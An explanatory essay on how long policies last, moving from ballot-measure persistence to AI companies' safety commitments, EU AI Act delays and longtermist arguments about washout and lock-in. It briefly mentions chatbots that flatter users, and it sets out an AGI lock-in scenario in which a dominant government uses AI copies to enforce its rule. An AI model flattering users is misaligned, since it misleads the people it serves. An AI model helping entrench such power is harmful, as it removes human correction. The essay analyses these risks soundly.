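The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied measures in American states that came within 2.5 percentage points of the vote share they needed, usually 50 per cent. He chose close votes because popular measures are more likely both to pass and to survive, so comparing all the measures that passed with all those that failed would be misleading. His data go back to 1900 and cover more than 800 policies, according to Stanford IRISS's *Zach Freitas-Groff*.

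A measure that wins 50.3 per cent of the vote has almost the same support as one that wins 49.7 per cent. Bad weather on polling day could have reversed either result. Chance therefore largely decides which of these measures become law, so those that narrowly fail can serve as a control group for those that narrowly pass.

A measure with 52 per cent support is a little more popular than one with 48 per cent, so researchers use a regression discontinuity design, which estimates the difference at the 50 per cent threshold. Suppose that, decades later, 84 per cent of measures that won 52 per cent of the vote are in force, as are 82 per cent of those that won 51 per cent. A line through these points reaches 80 per cent at the threshold. Suppose also that 38 per cent of measures that won 49 per cent are in force, as are 36 per cent of those that won 48 per cent. Their line reaches 40 per cent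 at the threshold. Passing then raises the chance of being in force by 40 percentage points, whereas comparing the 52 and 48 per cent groups directly would give 48 points.

### How long the winners kept their lead

Freitas-Groff found that measures that narrowly passed were about 40 percentage points more likely to be in force than those that narrowly failed, whether 20, 40 or 100 years after the vote. After 100 years, just under 80 per cent of those that passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that failed.

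Immediately after the vote, all the winning measures are law and none of the losing ones are, a difference of 100 percentage points. That difference shrinks by about 60 points, mostly in the first decades. Only about a third of the decline comes from repeals. The rest comes from losing measures that pass later, so the control group partly catches up, as it did in many of the school programmes.

*The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023), a second study of close votes, shows how this can happen in local referendums on preserving land. Places where a measure narrowly failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums than places where one narrowly passed.

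Charities that campaign for new laws often assume that a win adds about five years to the time a policy is in force. If a win makes the policy 40 percentage points more likely to be in force throughout the following century, it adds about 40 years on average, eight times the usual assumption. The figure is slightly higher if we count the larger gap at the start. Freitas-Groff thinks the true figure is probably at least 100 years, but most of those years lie beyond the period he could observe.

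These figures apply to a measure that is already on the ballot. A campaign that proposes a neglected policy and wins may do more, because perhaps nobody else would have proposed it. Freitas-Groff estimates that effect at around 60 points, assuming a later attempt would matter as much as the first. Very popular measures would probably have passed eventually anyway. In his simulations, the effect after 100 years was about a quarter smaller for policies with more than 55 per cent support.

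### Why so few people reopen the question

Freitas-Groff's explanation is that a measure reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and interest then falls back to its normal level. Whichever side won, few people care enough afterwards to start another campaign.

If this is right, policies that people care about all the time should be less persistent, and they were, though the difference was modest. Passing made less of a lasting difference for measures that had received more news coverage before the election season, and for those that directly affected more people.

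Another possible explanation is that repeal is difficult, since a campaign needs signatures, money and votes. This must be part of the answer, because if repeal took no effort, even slight interest in it would be enough. But persistence differed little between states where it is easy to get a measure on the ballot and states where it is hard. Freitas-Groff also found no evidence that policies gain support once they are in place.

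Neither a policy's expected effect on public finances nor its judged importance predicted how persistent it was, so the laws don't survive only because they are trivial. Excluding policies that had arguably become obsolete increased the estimated effect of passing, because legislators often repeal such laws.

### Being in force and having an effect

Freitas-Groff recorded whether a policy, or some version of it, was in force, but not whether it changed anything. A ban on small cages for hens could stay in force for 50 years without a single inspection. It could also stay in force but no longer have any effect because farmers had given up cages for other reasons. Assuming that a policy's benefits last only a short time may therefore be more reasonable than it looks, if the charity is making a rough allowance for these possibilities.

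Supporters of a failed measure might also achieve the same aim through a different law. Freitas-Groff found little sign of this, but he could have missed laws that were only loose substitutes. He also had too few measures on any single subject to say whether, for example, pollution rules last longer than others.

The main results come from votes in American states, but he found similar patterns in smaller samples of state legislation, acts of Congress and referendums abroad. Winning seemed to matter less for policies that politicians can adjust by degrees. Failed proposals in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, and taxes followed a similar pattern. In an AI example from California, the governor vetoed a broad safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a narrower one, SB 53, a year later.

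### The White House pledges of 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights from theft, share information about risks, label AI-made images and sound, and report what their models could and could not do. The pledges were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

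*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions and scores each company on them, using public evidence from the company up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. The table shows how many companies met some of the criteria.

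| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the models can do | 16 |
| Report what the models should not be used for | 15 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Empower teams working on trust and safety | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

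Companies did best where keeping the promise also helped them sell their products. Wang and colleagues point out that the market already rewards a company for describing what its model can do. Protecting model weights had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, at 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

A company that scored zero on a promise may still have kept it, because Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies had published, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some of the promises were also so vague that the two scorers disagreed on about a quarter of their first judgements.

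A high score doesn't show that the pledge had an effect, either, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without it. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the pledges better. Crediting the pledges for high scores would be similar to the mistake American officials made when they judged job-training centres by how many trainees found work. The White House also created no system for checking whether the companies kept their pledges.

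The government later rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which had the force of law, but left the voluntary pledges alone. In Freitas-Groff's terms, only the pledges survived. But an unenforced promise can survive simply because nobody has a reason to cancel it.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and to state in them what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

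Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since followed, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The Seoul summit can't have prompted all of these frameworks, since Anthropic's came eight months before it.

Counting frameworks shows only that the companies wrote them. Wang and colleagues scored only the White House pledges, so their results do not show how well companies have followed their frameworks. The harder part of the promise is to hold back a valuable model when competitors are releasing theirs, and the changes to Anthropic's framework give some idea of how well that part can last under competitive pressure.

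### Nine versions of one company's policy

Under the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, each level of AI capability required certain safeguards, and Anthropic would pause if it could not put them in place in time. The second version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

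The early lapses were small. After the first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had finished one set of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of others. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

A larger but less visible change came in a footnote to the second version. The first version had let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The footnote let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability level without equivalent safeguards. The promise to pause was therefore conditional well before Anthropic dropped it.

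Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The table shows the main changes that Williams and Freund describe.

| | Before version 3.0 | In version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall short | Pause, with the exception above | No promise to pause |
| Current protections against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Kept, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by hostile governments | Required for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
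| AI that can replace a junior researcher | Anthropic must explain how it has made the risks acceptable | No longer a threshold |
| Public assessment of overall risk | Not promised | Every three to six months |
| Public list of safety goals | Not promised | Promised, but the goals are not binding |

Anthropic argued that the risk from AI depends on what every leading developer does. If it paused alone, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that the old policy discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had reached a higher level would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

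This second argument had become urgent. On 10 February, Anthropic said its newest model could not yet replace a junior researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, it abandoned that threshold for a much higher one. The timing looks convenient, but Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says he had been pushing for the change for about a year.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by AI companies worthless. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Whether or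 not this counts as a broken promise, anyone who took the 2023 text as a forecast of what Anthropic would promise in 2026 would have been wrong about its most important part.

The early text better predicted what happened to the protections against chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky stresses how much work these took to build. Anthropic still commits to them regardless of what competitors do, which may be easier now that much of the work is done.

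Even so, those protections, which include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, did not cover everything. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an August 2026 risk report in which Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been off for some of its contractors for 11 months. The danger was probably smaller than it would have been with anonymous members of the public. Still, anyone who had checked only the written policy would have missed the gap, which became public through the kind of report that the rewritten policy had introduced.

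Some later changes made the policy stronger. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met a filter-testing goal in October, almost three months early. But Anthropic sets these goals and judges its own progress. According to Anthropic, the ninth version of the policy, from July, was still current in early December.

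Anthropic has also made new promises. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. He calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", but he wants legislation to slow the most advanced work. A law that applied to every American developer would partly answer the company's objection to slowing down alone.

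Anthropic's policy may also have a lasting effect through legislation. Williams and Freund write that company frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU's AI Act. These laws could preserve some of what the policy started even if Anthropic weakened it further. Researchers who reviewed only Anthropic's policy would miss this effect.

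### The AI Act's moving deadlines

The EU's AI Act became law on 1 August 2024, but its obligations were to begin in stages. Some of the most demanding rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, mark exams or assess people for loans. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 (Euronews, 2025). The European Parliament approved the changes in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline (Cooley).

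EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and those built into products have until 2 August 2028. The changes also mean that the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, although the Commission can set equivalent safety requirements under another law.

Legislators also added a restriction, a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban was due to begin in December 2026. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, by Slovenia's regulator AKOS, says that the Act keeps its basic approach of matching rules to risks and that most of the changes concern deadlines.

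A researcher using Freitas-Groff's method would correctly record that the AI Act was still in force after two years, even though its main rules for high-risk systems had not yet applied. Those rules may already have had some effect, because companies could prepare for them, but nobody can yet measure the effect of requiring companies to obey them.

A 16-month delay would hardly matter for a rule that then lasted 40 years. It matters more for AI, which changes so quickly that the systems in use in late 2027 may differ greatly from those the legislators had in mind. The delay would also matter more if it led to further delays.

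### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

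On 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

It is too early to judge the accord. Its deadline for hiring an auditor improves on the 2023 pledges because it is easy to check. But a signed contract would show only that a company had adopted the measure. Evidence of an effect would be that a company changed its plans because of what an auditor found.

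### Why some promises might last longer

Legal force seems to make changing a policy slower and more public. Delaying the AI Act took about eight months and required votes in Parliament and the Council, while Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in less than three years without a legislative vote. But the rescinded executive order shows that legal force doesn't guarantee a policy will last, and the EU delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules before they had applied to anyone.

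The referendum data can't show how much legal force matters, because every measure would have become law if it had passed. Freitas-Groff's best guess is that company policies don't last as long as laws, though he is very unsure.

The AI cases better fit the idea that promises last when they are easy to keep. Companies readily described their models' abilities but published little evidence of expensive security measures. Anthropic kept the protections it had already built and dropped the promises that could later have forced it to stop or spend heavily. European legislators postponed demanding obligations for many businesses while adding a ban that few companies would want to oppose in public.

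Among the ballot measures, by contrast, the expected cost to public finances did not predict persistence. This may be because millions of taxpayers share the cost of a ballot measure, and most have little reason to campaign against it, whereas an AI company bears the full cost of its own safety promise and can rewrite it.

A body with a stake in a rule might also help it last, but there is little evidence for this. Nobody was responsible for checking the White House pledges, and companies complied unevenly. Wang and colleagues gave members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, an average score of 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for other companies. But the members were also the leading developers, with more money and more reason to publish safety work. Anthropic's trust existed before the 2026 rewrite and did not prevent it.

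Attention may matter more than any of these. Most ballot measures last because people stop thinking about them, but people are still thinking about AI. Each new generation of models gives companies and governments a reason to revisit the rules, and deadlines and capability thresholds are easy to adjust. Freitas-Groff's evidence suggests that such rules are less likely to last than the average ballot measure. Less prominent rules, such as a duty to file regular reports, might last longer.

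The five AI cases are too few and too recent to test any of these explanations properly. The oldest is less than three and a half years old, and the cases are not independent. Anthropic, for example, signed the White House pledges and the 2026 accord and also wrote its own policy. There is also no control group of promises that companies almost made. The high-risk rules will provide a clearer test in December 2027, when European legislators will either let them apply or postpone them again.

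## Whether distant effects wash out or lock in

Freitas-Groff's record of ballot measures is unusually long, but it covers only about a century. Longtermists care about much later effects. They hold that the best choices today are often those that are best for the far future, because far more people could live then than are alive now. Tarsney notes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that humanity could survive on Earth for some 500 million years. Even a tiny improvement that lasted that long would outweigh anything a school or a drug achieves in a decade.

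The main objection is that distant effects wash out. The effects of most actions shrink as other events overtake them, and our uncertainty about whatever remains grows faster than the number of people it could affect. If that is right, distant benefits add little to an action's expected value (the probability-weighted average of its possible results), and near effects should guide our choices.

### Cities that recovered

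In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad supports the claim that effects shrink over time by citing research on American bombing in Japan and Vietnam. Researchers found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the areas that suffered most and least when they compared them half a century after the bombing. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

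These studies compare areas within a country, so they can't detect effects on the country as a whole. Thorstad acknowledges that the atomic bombing had a large effect of another kind, because it ended a major war. Population may also recover more easily than most things, since a ruined city keeps its harbour and the farmland around it.

Some effects seem to have lasted for centuries. The plough may have sharpened the division of labour between men and women, and the slave trade may have left the worst-hit parts of Africa with less trust and lower incomes. Thorstad replies that such findings are rare and often disputed, and that most of these events mattered just as much at the time. For example, the immediate harm of the slave trade was enough to show that it was wrong, whatever its effect on African incomes in 2000.

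The ballot measures are evidence against a general rule that effects vanish, since a narrow win still made a large difference to the law 100 years later. Historical evidence suggests that most effects shrink and a few last, but it is little help in predicting which will last.

An effect can also last and still add nothing to expected value if nobody can tell whether it will be good or bad. Thorstad gives the example of a driver who might crash into the future founder of a world government, or into her chief opponent. Rome's sack of Carthage changed the course of Western history, but it is still hard to say whether for better or worse. Schwitzgebel argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that nobody can justifiably claim to have a positive influence a billion years from now, though that conclusion leaves open whether we can have one over centuries.

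### How much weight a distant forecast deserves

Duncan Webb built a model of how growing uncertainty should affect a choice. It describes someone who starts with a prior, a belief about a programme's effect before seeing any evidence, and then receives an estimate of the effect in each future year. The estimates are right on average but contain random error, or noise, which increases with distance. If the prior and the noise both follow bell curves, and the prior has a mean of zero, then

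expected effect = estimate × prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

Suppose a programme's estimated benefit is 10 units in every future year, the prior variance is 25, and the noise variance grows by 2.5 a year.

| Years ahead | Noise variance | Weight on the estimate | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 83% | 8.3 |
| 10 | 25 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 90 | 225 | 10% | 1.0 |

For year 90 to count as much as year 2, the estimate for year 90 would have to be 83 units instead of 10. Distant effects can therefore outweigh early ones if the stakes grow quickly enough.

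The prior matters more as the horizon lengthens. A prior mean of zero implies that, before any evidence, a programme is as likely to do harm as good. Someone who expected such programmes to produce 4 units a year would forecast 4.6 units for year 90, with 3.6 coming from the prior.

In Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, Bernard estimated how quickly forecast noise grows. He used surrogate-index forecasts from eight long trials in poorer countries, with horizons of 1 to 20 years, and first corrected for their tendency to be too low. Some outcomes are harder to predict than others, so he compared forecasts of the same outcome made from shorter and longer early records. The average squared error grew by 0.0009 squared SD a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the data are also consistent with no growth.

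Bernard then assumed that noise would keep growing at that rate indefinitely and used a prior variance of 0.054, based on how much the trials' true effects varied. On these assumptions, the weight on an estimate falls to 10 per cent after 561 years and to 1 per cent after 6,168 years.

The post's introduction gives 1,600 and 18,000 years instead, but Rethink Priorities published the smaller figures in both the summary and the results table. The smaller figures also roughly match what the inputs imply. The weight reaches 10 per cent when the noise variance is nine times the prior variance, which takes 9 × 0.054 / 0.0009 = 540 years, or slightly longer with an unrounded growth rate. The larger figures probably come from an earlier draft.

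Neither set deserves much confidence, because Bernard had to extrapolate from 20 years of data to centuries. With growth at the top of the confidence interval, the weight reaches 10 per cent after 158 years. If noise grows at an increasing rate (in proportion to years^1.5), that takes only 68 years, and if it grows at a decreasing rate (years^0.67), it takes 13,276 years. Bernard chose these two curves as illustrations because he had too little data to estimate the real one.

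The shape of the curve also determines whether very distant benefits can add up to a large total. The next table uses Bernard's inputs to calculate the total expected benefit of a programme estimated to produce one unit of benefit every year.

| Estimated duration | Noise growth slows | Noise growth is steady | Noise growth speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 83 | 59 | 25 |
| 1,000 years | 530 | 170 | 33 |
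| 1 million years | 15,900 | 580 | 37 |

If noise grows at an increasing rate, everything after the first thousand years adds only 4 units, and the objection to longtermism holds for this programme. If noise grows steadily, the total keeps rising, but a million years of estimated benefit are worth only about ten times as much as the first century.

These totals assume the prior variance stays the same. If distant effects could be much larger than near ones, for better or worse, the prior variance should grow too, and estimates would keep more of their weight. If most effects shrink, as the bombing studies suggest, the prior variance should fall, and estimates would lose weight sooner.

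### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Tarsney models the problem as one of persistence, comparing two ways to spend $1 million. One is public health programmes in poor countries, which would yield about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of healthy life. The other is research to prevent pandemics that could end civilisation.

The benefit of saving civilisation lasts until what Tarsney calls a nullifying event. This could be a later catastrophe that would have destroyed civilisation anyway. It could also be the rise of another civilisation that would have filled the gap, for example because a new intelligent species evolved. If such events happen at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance that the rescue still makes a difference after *t* years is

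e^(−*r* × *t*)

At a rate of one per thousand years, the chance is 37 per cent after 1,000 years and about 0.005 per cent after 10,000.

Tarsney deliberately uses a low estimate of what the money could achieve. He assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving that period by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 50 trillion.

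A simplified version shows what this implies. If civilisation stays on Earth with 10 billion people in good health, the expected benefit in QALYs is

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 10¹⁰ / *r* = 0.0002 / *r*

The money would match the 10,000 QALYs from public health only if nullifying events were at least 50 million years apart on average. Tarsney thinks his figure for the money's effect could reasonably be several orders of magnitude higher. If it were a thousand times higher, an average gap of 50,000 years would be enough.

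The result changes again if people settle other stars, as Tarsney's main model assumes. He considers one scenario with 300 million people per star and another with the equivalent of 10²⁵, most of them simulated minds running on the star's energy. The stakes differ by a factor of about 30 quadrillion, so the result depends heavily on which scenario one takes seriously.

Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible assumptions it depends on tiny chances of astronomical payoffs. Someone could reasonably refuse to give up 10,000 years of healthy life for a one-in-50-trillion chance of saving civilisation, even if the gamble has the higher expected value.

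Thorstad accepts that longtermism may hold in some cases, such as the Space Guard Survey, which has found about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide for $70 million. He supposes that the impact of an undetected asteroid of this size would have a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity, and that at least 10¹³ people could live in the future. From this he calculates a cost of about $7 per future life saved. But he seems to leave out that such impacts happen only about once in 6,000 centuries. Including this raises the cost to about $42,000 per life for a century of protection, compared with several thousand dollars to save a life today. With larger estimates of the future population, which go up to 10⁵⁵, the survey still saves lives at a far lower cost.

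### How an effect could lock in

Lock-in would stop uncertainty from growing. In the invented example for Webb's model, suppose society settles into a lasting state in year 10, so the noise variance stays at 25. The expected effect in year 90 is then 5 units instead of 1, and it stays at 5 as long as the state lasts.

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that lock-in could happen within our lifetimes. He accepts that history has constantly changed course, but points out that a roulette ball is also unpredictable until it settles in a slot. Past rulers died, could not fix their successors' values and could not build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes, but new technology could remove all of these limits.

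MacAskill draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. A government that dominated the world and wanted its constitution to last could train an AGI to enforce it, put the AGI in charge of military and police robots, and store copies in many places. As working versions learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check that they still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

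Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in as a sharp fall in the number of ways some feature of society could plausibly turn out in the long run, so a society could be locked in while still changing. MacAskill suggests that space settlement might cause lock-in even if nobody planned it. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely.

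A regime could also lock in its power gradually. If it could hold power for 10 years, it might use them to secure the next 20, then the next 40, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Seven such periods, each twice as long as the last, cover 1,270 years. If the regime has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period, it has a 48 per cent chance of surviving all seven. With a constant 1 per cent risk of collapse each year, that chance would be about three in a million. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on the yearly risk falling as the regime gets older.

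MacAskill also responds to the view that only preventing extinction has lasting effects. If humans died out, he thinks it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation, and if no other species did, he gives aliens about an even chance of settling our region of space. That leaves roughly a one-in-four chance that nobody would replace us. Preventing extinction would then mainly affect who lives in our part of the universe, so anyone who thinks it very valuable must also believe that humans would do better than their replacements. Someone who accepts that judgement can't consistently dismiss all predictions about which human future would be better.

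### Doubts about lock-in

Nobody has built an AI system that can hold a goal reliably for decades. In the trading-world experiment, 164 contrary examples largely undid a motive that developers had trained into a model. A stored copy of the model would not drift this way, but it would also preserve any mistake in the original goal.

MacAskill's historical examples show that rulers often try to entrench their views, with mixed success. The medieval campaign against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, wiped them out. But Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. MacAskill can reply that Mary had a short reign and no AGI, so her failure is weak evidence about a ruler with AGI and a long reign.

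A harder problem is that lasting effects may be unpredictable. MacAskill suggests that America's founders might have shaped the very distant future, if the US is first to develop superintelligent AI and builds their liberal values into institutions that AI enforces. Nobody in 1787 could have forecast that. Lock-in would keep effects from shrinking, but people would still have to know beforehand which actions would lead to a good outcome.

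That may be easier for people who live close to the event. A cruel dictator with permanent power would clearly be bad, but it is much harder to say which voting system or allocation of star systems would work out best over thousands of years. The case for acting now is therefore stronger for preventing clearly bad forms of lock-in than for choosing particular institutions to make permanent.

### When the long run begins

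How soon effects could lock in depends partly on when AGI arrives. When MacAskill wrote in August 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 77 per cent chance of AGI, on one definition, by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. He expects AGI to speed up technological change so much that several routes to lock-in could open within years or decades.

This could make the relevant horizon for work on AI much shorter. Suppose a safety rule matters mainly if it is still in force when AGI arrives, and it has a 3 per cent chance of repeal each year. A rule that starts in 2026 has a 56 per cent chance of surviving until 2045, but only a 10 per cent chance of surviving until 2100. If AGI arrives early, the rule's effect has less time to wash out, but there is also less time to correct a bad rule.

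The same date makes the old evidence on schooling less reliable. A child who starts preschool at four in 2026 will be 23 in 2045, about the age at which the earnings gains in Moving to Opportunity began to appear. Forecasts based on earlier cohorts assume that education will still affect earnings in much the same way. AGI could make that assumption false around the time the benefits would appear.

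The forecasts are uncertain too. Metaculus forecasters gave a 23 per cent chance that AGI would not arrive by 2045, so a plan that works only if AGI arrives by then is at least that likely to fail.

### Plans that can change

People who can adjust their plans need less foresight. Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, model a decision-maker, such as a firm or a town, that has to keep up with a changing environment. In each period it loses

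½ × (choice − ideal choice)² + ½ × *α* × (change in choice)²

where *α* measures how costly change is. Because the costs are squared, sudden changes are expensive. If *α* is 1, raising a sea wall by four metres at once costs 8 units, while raising it by one metre in each of four periods costs 2. A long warning is therefore valuable.

But the decision-maker also receives new forecasts in every period. Millner and Heyen found that a decision-maker with a fixed total amount of accuracy to divide among forecasts would put most of it into those one to four periods ahead and very little into those more than ten periods ahead, even when changing course carries a large penalty. An accurate forecast of the distant future loses much of its value if good short-range forecasts will arrive in time to act on.

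The result does not apply to every decision. AEA's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) gives the counterexample of a farmer who has planted the wrong crop and can't switch halfway through the season. Millner and Heyen also assume that the decision-maker is too small to affect its environment, so their model suits a town adapting to climate change but not the world's governments deciding how much to emit. By the same reasoning, it is a better fit for a school deciding how to use AI than for a company deciding what kind of AI to build.

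Lock-in is the opposite case, because it removes the chance to adjust. Long-range forecasts would be most valuable just before lock-in, but the evidence for forecasts is weakest over such long horizons. This is a good reason to avoid irreversible steps where possible, even if current estimates slightly favor them.

### Checking progress before the payoff

Supporters of work with a distant payoff can still make claims that people can check early. Tarsney lists four factors that determine the value of trying to make a lasting difference, and each suggests a question that supporters can answer in advance. The table applies these questions to a hypothetical law that requires outside audits of AI developers.

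| What has to be true | What supporters could predict before the law passes |
|---|---|
| The new state of affairs is better | Within two years, auditors find serious problems that the developers had missed |
| The work makes it more likely | The law passes in places with a campaign more often than in similar places without one |
| It lasts | After five years, the law is in force and developers still comply |
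| The alternative would also have lasted | After five years, most places without the law still have no such audits |

The last row is easy to forget, but if every developer would have hired auditors within a year anyway, the law's long-run effect is small, however well the audits work. Written predictions also make it harder for supporters to later pick whichever result looks best, a risk with studies that measure many outcomes, such as the Perry study.

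The follow-up needs a date and a budget from the start, so that it happens even if the early results are disappointing. Repeated checks also provide the short-range information that Millner and Heyen's decision-maker relies on.

Reversible steps, such as a law that expires unless legislators renew it, limit the damage from a wrong forecast, but they also make it easier for opponents to undo a good policy. A sensible compromise is to make a policy easy to change while the evidence is limited, and harder to change once it has passed several checks.

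Following the same users of an AI product for years would be a useful check, because ratings of single answers could not show whether a flattering chatbot left people better or worse off. A company could randomly vary how readily its chatbot agrees with users and then measure their decisions, friendships and wellbeing each year, much as Pandora varied its advertisements for 21 months. The company would have to keep the difference between the groups each time it replaced the model, or the study would lose its control group.
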